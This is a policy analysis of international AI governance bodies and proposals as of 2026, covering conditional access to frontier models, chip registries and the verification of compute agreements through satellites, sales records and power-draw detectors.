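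This is a reason for caution, though engineers from these companies know a lot about what an assessor can measure in practice. The criteria will be voluntary unless a government or a large customer demands them. A regulator that wants to use them should first have its own testers, or NAAIMES, look for what the companies left out.

### What is missing

| Body | Members | US and China | Function | Legal force | Concrete result |
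|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | US only | Science, testing | Operating, no binding force | Guidance for evaluators, 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | No country is a member | Science | UN resolution, findings not binding | Preliminary report, 2026 |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Open to both | Dialogue | UN resolution, no binding rules | First session, 2026 |
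| OECD reporting system | Developers that volunteer | US belongs to the OECD, China doesn't | Standards | Operating, voluntary | About 20 reports in the first round |
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | US only | Dialogue, standards | Voluntary | Hiroshima code, 2023 |
| AI summits | Varies with the host | Both endorsed the New Delhi text | Dialogue | Voluntary | Companies' promises in Seoul, 2024 |
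| WAICO | 37 countries | China only | Dialogue, some access | Agreement signed, organisation still forming | 29 founders and 8 later members |
| EU AI Office | 27 EU countries | Neither, but it regulates companies from both | Standards, enforcement | In force and binding | Code of practice, 2025 |
| Paris Call | Nine governments on the longer list, plus companies | Neither | Standards, testing | Signed, voluntary | Promise of a public repository |
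| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | Both are in the G20 | Standards | Proposed | None yet |
| Guterres's framework | UN members, if they agree | Both are in the UN | Standards, testing | Proposed | None yet |
| Appia Foundation | 13 companies at launch | US companies, no Chinese ones | Standards | Private and voluntary | Plan for shared assessment criteria |

A common complaint is that the world has plenty of science and dialogue about AI, but little access for poorer countries and little enforcement against frontier developers. A list of requests that Bremmer and colleagues drew up for the UN in late 2023 is a fair way to test this complaint. They asked for broad access to the means of building AI, objective assessments of AI, a way to monitor and respond to dangerous incidents, and accountability, possibly with enforcement. Three years later, the panel provides the assessments,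 but the rest exists in fragments, such as the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up.

The complaint is largely right, but it overstates how well these bodies handle science and dialogue. There are plenty of reports, including the separate International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and is also chaired by Bengio. Evidence is harder to get because companies hold some of the best data on how fast AI is improving. METR saw some of it only because Anthropic gave it access, and no international scientific body has a right to such access. Dialogue is limited too, since the bodies that include both the United States and China have no binding force, and neither country belongs to the one body that does.

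Access is even scarcer. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund the pools, but nobody has yet announced who would pay. A pool of 1,000 data-centre chips could run about 50 copies of Kimi K3, which needs around 20 chips per copy. Universities and ministries in a region could then use and adapt a strong open-weight model, although the pool would be far too small to train one like it. Burnham has also offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries, which may happen sooner because it needs no treaty.

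Regulation of the major developers by California and the EU works reasonably well for Californians and Europeans. But without an international body, a hospital in Nairobi that an American model breaks into would have to rely on a foreign regulator to take an interest. The government-backed Paris Call recognises this problem and states that the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, but it does not propose a court or a fund.

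### How developing countries see their place

Kenya is the only developing country in NAAIMES, and Sierra Leone is the only one among the nine governments on the longer Paris Call list. WAICO and the UN bodies are far more representative and give countries outside the richest group the most seats, but these bodies decide the least and cannot compel an American developer to do anything.

Their leaders want different things from taking part. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Her summit ended with a call for more investment in the Global South's capacity, so she evidently thinks being heard is not enough. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised WAICO as a potential leading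 institution. He was speaking as a guest at the launch, so he is not an impartial judge, but 37 countries did choose to join.

The UN panel's members have also complained that evidence often does not "reflect local realities", according to the United Nations. A safety test in English is weak evidence of how a model answers in Swahili. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quoted Bengio's objection that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely set AI's speed and direction. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, from the Nigerian civil society group Media Rights Agenda, emphasizes the panel's warning that countries won't share the benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills.

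Civil society groups are more present in Paris than in most of these bodies. The Canadian list of signatories includes four research and policy groups, among them Bengio's LawZero and SaferAI. But at least three of the four are based in France or Canada, so they can hardly represent people in Lagos or Dhaka. CeSIA criticized the declaration's lack of force, which is a separate problem from who took part.

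A seat is also of little use to a government that can't check what it hears. Joint testing can help. Kenya's institute, for example, took part in both of the network's 2025 exercises, in which the United States is not listed, and so practiced running the same tests as Britain and Japan. A country with even a few trained testers can question results from a developer or another government instead of taking them on trust.

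## Proposed institutions and the exchange of access for safety rules

Several of the international institutions proposed by researchers and AI companies rely on conditional access, in which a country gets advanced AI in return for enforcing agreed safety rules and letting others check that it does. This exchange combines all three principles. No existing international body offers countries access to frontier models on such terms.

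### Four jobs for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, each with its own job and historical models.

| Job | Proposed body | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC |
| Set standards and check compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, IAEA |
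| Distribute the benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the IAEA's fuel bank |
| Research safety together | AI Safety Project | CERN |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research, and governments approve its main conclusions line by line. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Much less research has been published on the risks of advanced AI, and companies hold a lot of the best evidence. Ho and colleagues also worry that governments could more easily distort conclusions about AI because the science is immature.

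The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. Governments can refuse flights from countries that fall short, which gives every country with an airline a reason to comply. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports in the same way. AI imports would be harder to block, however, because a model's answers and published weights cross borders over the internet, whereas an aeroplane has to land where officials can stop it. Developers also replace their models within months, often before an international committee could agree on a standard for them, while aircraft stay in service for decades.

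The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material, inspects the sites that hold it and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Uranium suits this approach because it is scarce and nobody can copy it. The agency also works from a stable estimate that about 8 kilograms of plutonium could make a bomb, but no such figure exists for AI. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a limit on computing power that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in 2028.

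CERN, the European physics laboratory, exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for any one university and then for small countries. An AI Safety Project would similarly pool computers and researchers. Unlike CERN, which owns its accelerators, the project would have to borrow models from companies that fear theft. It might also draw safety researchers away from the developers who most need them. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a developer. They also point out that much testing needs only hosted access, and that research on a model's inner workings needs the model's weights but can often use an older model.

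For sharing benefits, the closest comparison is Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. A Frontier AI Collaborative could negotiate cheap access to models and pay for versions in neglected languages. Unlike vaccines, however, models are of little use to people without electricity, an internet connection and some skill, and they can also help attackers.

### Belfield's four institutions

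Most of these bodies would have to persuade countries to take part. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would give countries a stronger incentive by offering access to the advanced chips that companies need to train and run frontier models.

The proposal starts with national regulation. A company would have to notify its government before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Later, the company would also have to submit a risk assessment, protect its model weights from spies, let auditors see how its data centres are being used, and eventually wait for permission to release the model. A company that refused could not accumulate the chips for a frontier training run.

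An International AI Agency would then align these national rules and check that countries enforce them. Like the IAEA, it would have a mandate both to spread the technology's benefits and to keep it safe. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of government testers and the AI summits. It would begin with joint tests, move to common safeguards and remote monitoring, and only then try inspections. This could take a long time. The IAEA agreed on its model for inspections in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

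Under the third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. They would give each chip an identity number, record every sale in a registry and audit a random sample of owners. Later chips could allow remote location checks, because a chip moved to another continent takes slightly longer to respond to a signal. Belfield thinks chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each sensitive nuclear item, but only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making an advanced chip. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country can't stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

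Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. In Belfield's judgement, this partnership would be better than a private project or a purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race. He ranks it second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. Members would either use the models through a central service or let licensed organisations in each country hold copies of the weights. The United States would probably make the decisions and consult the other members.

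The plan's main strength is that a government could take each early step for its own reasons. A chip registry, for example, would help enforce today's export controls even if nobody founded the agency. The plan's main weakness is the assumption that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power from a supply chain that America's allies control. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling otherwise. He expects the agency to exclude China, and Chinese open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

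The partnership also fits badly with the aim of spreading power. Belfield acknowledges that it could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. Allies might want more than consultation after an American order cut them off from Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

### The proposals of 2026

Altman's proposal comes closest to conditional access. On 1 July, the day Fable returned, he called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He thought the forum could also govern the AI labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race. Lehane had put the exchange even more directly at the G7 summit two weeks earlier, describing common standards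 as a pathway to "ongoing and continued access" to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Neither account explains who would decide whether a country had followed the rules.

OpenAI's plan of 21 September is more detailed but much weaker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the company wants CAISI and national industry bodies to develop technical standards, building on AI safety institutes in ten countries, including India and Kenya. The standards could cover how much of a company's research AI does by itself, when a person must review that research, and how to classify and report incidents. OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

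In June, Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when necessary. In September, OpenAI still wanted common approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A standard could define when to do so, but under OpenAI's plan only national law could make a company comply.

Amodei would give a regulator that power. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, likens Anthropic's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because the government could block a release or reverse it after a failed test. OpenAI's blueprint for American law, published eight days earlier, would also make testing compulsory, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore delay useful models under Amodei's plan and let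 dangerous ones through under OpenAI's.

Amodei's regulator would be American, however, so people elsewhere would have to rely on its judgement. Experience in aviation suggests this is risky. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China and the EU grounded the model before the FAA did, because they had their own regulators. According to Fudan University, Amodei's proposed international coalition of allies would share parts of the AI supply chain, coordinate on risk and tighten controls on chip exports.

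China's foreign ministry treats access to AI as every country's right, not as a reward for good behaviour. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes institutions that could serve a similar aim. Countries would agree on how to manage computing power, chips, data and algorithms, and would borrow the World Trade Organization's methods for preventing monopolies and settling disputes. A country that couldn't buy chips might be able to bring a case against the seller's government. Developing countries have good reason to like this idea, but trade law already lets governments restrict exports for national security. The WTO's appeals body also stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

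| Proposal | Power over developers | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Inspections, and loss of chips for countries that don't comply | Advanced chips |
| Altman's forum | Unclear | Access to the technology |
| OpenAI's September plan | None, unless national law adopts the standards | Compatible rules |
| Amodei's regulator and coalition | The American government can block or reverse a release | Shared supply chains for allies |
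| *Advancing a Global Framework* | Rules that countries agree on | Fairer access to chips and computing power |

### What inspectors could check

Every version of the exchange needs someone to check compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' task into confirming that a country's declared data centres are doing what it says they are, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones.

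| What to check | Possible methods | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registry, factory inspections, location checks | Chips sold before the registry began, smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Large training runs | Sensors on chips and network cables, repeating a sample of the work | Small runs, disguised runs, cheaper training methods |
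| Test results | Repeating the tests on the declared model | Dangers that the tests don't cover |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can find it. A site with 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling that hospitals and supermarkets have, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

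Sales records help but leave large gaps. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They believe even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government hides it.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training project uses perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and one with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. So today the sites that are easiest to hide are too slow to matter much. But if better methods cut the computation needed to train the same model tenfold in two years, the 1,000-chip site could train it in about 290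 days. An agreement that relies on finding data centres would need to lower its threshold regularly, and would become harder to enforce each time.

Known data centres are more promising. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves one. On request, the operator would have to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. The method tests whether a declaration is true, but someone would still have to decide whether the declared work is allowed.

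In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the simpler approach of measuring the electric current that a chip draws. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector was built using only current recorded while the chip was idle or running a finished model, both of which the hypothetical agreement allowed. Although it was given no examples of training, which the agreement prohibited, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

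However, the detector relied on recordings of permitted work. If an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made those recordings, the detector could learn to accept training and would give no sign that anything was wrong. In one test, adding 18 samples of training to 340 of permitted work was enough to make it miss one kind of hidden training. Kimpson also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Inspectors would probably need to make their recordings under close supervision and combine this method with others.

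Baker and colleagues recommend combining six methods that fail in different ways: security features inside chips, devices on network cables, sensors that measure signals such as power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The three that rely on people could start fairly soon, but it will be possible to cheat the three hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates one modest measure, jointly monitoring what goes in and out of a data centre's gates, as highly feasible within two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspections already possible, though they take a lot of labour and inspectors can't always be present.

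Inspectors can rerun a test, and the methods above could help them confirm that they tested the model the company uses, but passing the test doesn't show that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues leave open which technical rules would achieve a government's aims. Verification also focuses mostly on large amounts of computing power, so it would do little about a small group that retrains a stolen or downloaded model.

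### What a country gets for complying

The best-known exchange of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return they can get peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s. Today it has nine. The treaty only partly explains the lower number, since American security guarantees also mattered, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

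AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make the exchange harder. A model that repairs software flaws can also exploit them, whereas a power station cannot be used as a bomb. Most countries were never going to build a frontier model, so they have less to give up. They can offer to regulate the data centres on their territory, report incidents, pursue criminals and refuse to shelter companies that are avoiding the rules elsewhere. Access to AI is also harder to withhold than access to a reactor, because anyone can download a fairly good model.

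An invented example shows why the last difference matters. Suppose a country values access to frontier models at 10, and complying with the rules reduces that value by 3. Its best alternative, perhaps an older open-weight model, is worth 4. Joining is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the country joins. If open models improve until the alternative is worth 8, the country stays out, because joining is still worth 7.

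| Situation | Joining | Staying out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Open models improve | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8 | No |
| Open models improve, but compliance costs only 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Open models improve, but members also get aid worth 2 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 8 | Yes |

The last two rows suggest how the exchange could still work without restricting open models. One way is to make compliance cheaper, for instance by paying for inspectors and letting small countries share a regulator. Compliance is also less of a burden when a country would want the rules anyway. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries follow the international standards against money laundering without belonging to the body that sets them, because they consider the standards useful.

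The numbers also depend on the task, so the exchange is likely to work best for cyber defence and other tasks where being a few months behind has serious consequences.

An agreement like Belfield's, which offers chips rather than hosted models, would preserve some influence over a country that turns to open models, because the country would still need chips to run them. But withholding chips is less targeted than withholding models, because a country without chips can't run its hospitals' AI systems either. Withholding them would also give China a good opportunity to sell its own.

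### Sharing benefits between countries

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to give AI resources to countries that are behind in the technology, partly to encourage them to sign a safety agreement. Leading countries might support this too, because new users are potential customers. One proposal would also have certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

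Belfield discusses two reasons for sharing. The first is fairness, because people everywhere bear some of the risk from AI and so should get some of the benefits. The second is that poor countries have something to exchange. In agreements on biodiversity, they supply genetic resources and receive a share of the benefits. For AI, they could point to the public data that developers use for training, or offer to prevent misuse on their territory that might hurt people abroad.

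Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who organised the 2025 Paris summit, had called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. Divided among the 134 countries of the G77, €500 million would come to about €3.7 million each. That could support a small testing institute or a translation project, but it's unlikely to persuade a government to adopt costly rules.

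Conditional benefits can also hurt people who aren't responsible for breaking the rules. If a country fails an audit and loses a model that helps nurses diagnose malaria, patients suffer for their government's mistake. Trade restrictions would be especially harsh on countries that want to comply but have no regulator. A better design would offer ordinary, well-tested AI to everyone and attach conditions only to dangerous capabilities, funding for new systems and large numbers of chips.

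### Does it only reward the powerful?

Critics of the nuclear treaty have long complained that it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. Conditional access to AI could do the same. The leading countries and companies would write the rules, judge everyone else and keep the best models. Belfield expects that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, might resent having to qualify for them.

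Supporters of such an exchange reply that the powerful already decide who gets advanced AI, with fewer rules. The United States restricts chip sales to China without setting out what China could do to end the restrictions. Under a published agreement, a country would at least know what it had to do to get access. But this argument holds only if someone other than the leading countries judges compliance, and if the same safety rules apply to a developer in San Francisco as to one in Riyadh.

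Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that the G7 governments accept the executives' offer on standards only if governments and civil society help write them and the standards are enforceable. Altman's forum could hold a small country to the rules by cutting off its access, but a company that broke them would lose nothing unless the forum could also penalize developers, for example with fines or a ban on sales in member countries.

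### Can a country rely on the offer?

Americans built most of the best closed models, and their government showed in June that it can cut off foreign users overnight. Suppose a country in the invented example joins and reorganises its public services around a frontier model. If it then loses access, it has to switch in a hurry and gets 1 instead of 10, though it has already paid the cost of 3. Joining is worth 7 − 9r on average, where r is the chance of losing access. Staying out is worth 4, so the country should refuse to join if it thinks r is more than one in three.

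The promise of access therefore needs to be as enforceable as Brookings wants the companies' promises to be. An agreement could list the grounds for suspending a country, require notice except in an emergency, and let an independent panel reverse the decision. It might also create a reserve modeled on the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which keeps uranium for countries whose normal supply fails through no fault of their own. An AI reserve could hold a recent model and enough chips to run essential services for a few months. A determined president could still break the agreement, but a reserve would make a cutoff less damaging and therefore less useful as a threat.

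### Would it spread dangerous capabilities?

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Trading access for promises could go wrong in the same way if a member government used a frontier model to break into its neighbours' networks. A larger membership would also mean more officials who could leak or sell their access.

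Hosted access reduces this danger. Ho and colleagues also suggest excluding governments that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. These are good answers, but they conflict with the reply to the previous objection, because a country's access is most reliable when it holds the weights, which is also when others can do least about misuse.

A compromise would be to put copies of the model in a few neutral countries and require several members to agree before anyone could switch one off. Belfield describes a related technique, in which chips start a large training run only after every party has approved it. Shared control would protect users from a single government's bad decision, but it would slow the response to a real emergency. Members could reduce that delay by letting any one of them suspend the riskiest functions, such as writing exploits, for a few days while the rest of the model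 kept working.

### What would bind the leading states?

Conditional access works by withholding something that a country lacks, but the United States already has frontier models. In the example, it gets 10 whether or not it joins, so complying would only reduce its payoff by 3. The same is increasingly true of China. The nuclear treaty also has this flaw. The five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but more than fifty years later they all still have nuclear weapons, and no other country can withhold anything that would make them disarm.

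Leading states would therefore need some other reason to join. They might accept limits if their rivals did too, which depends on the incentives to race and on verification that both sides trust. They also want customers, so if the EU, India, Japan and Brazil agreed to buy frontier AI only from countries that let inspectors in, American companies would have a strong commercial reason to support inspections. Allies could also use the chokepoints they control as leverage, though Belfield doubts that they could credibly build a rival project if the United States excluded them.

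The hardest objection to answer is still that the exchange could persuade many countries to regulate AI without affecting the two where developers train most of the frontier models. A leading state could help by accepting inspections first. The five nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian sites, although the treaty doesn't require them to. The United States could similarly invite foreign inspectors into one large data centre to try out the sensors and network devices. It would give up little of its lead, and other countries would have some evidence that the rules applied to Americans too.
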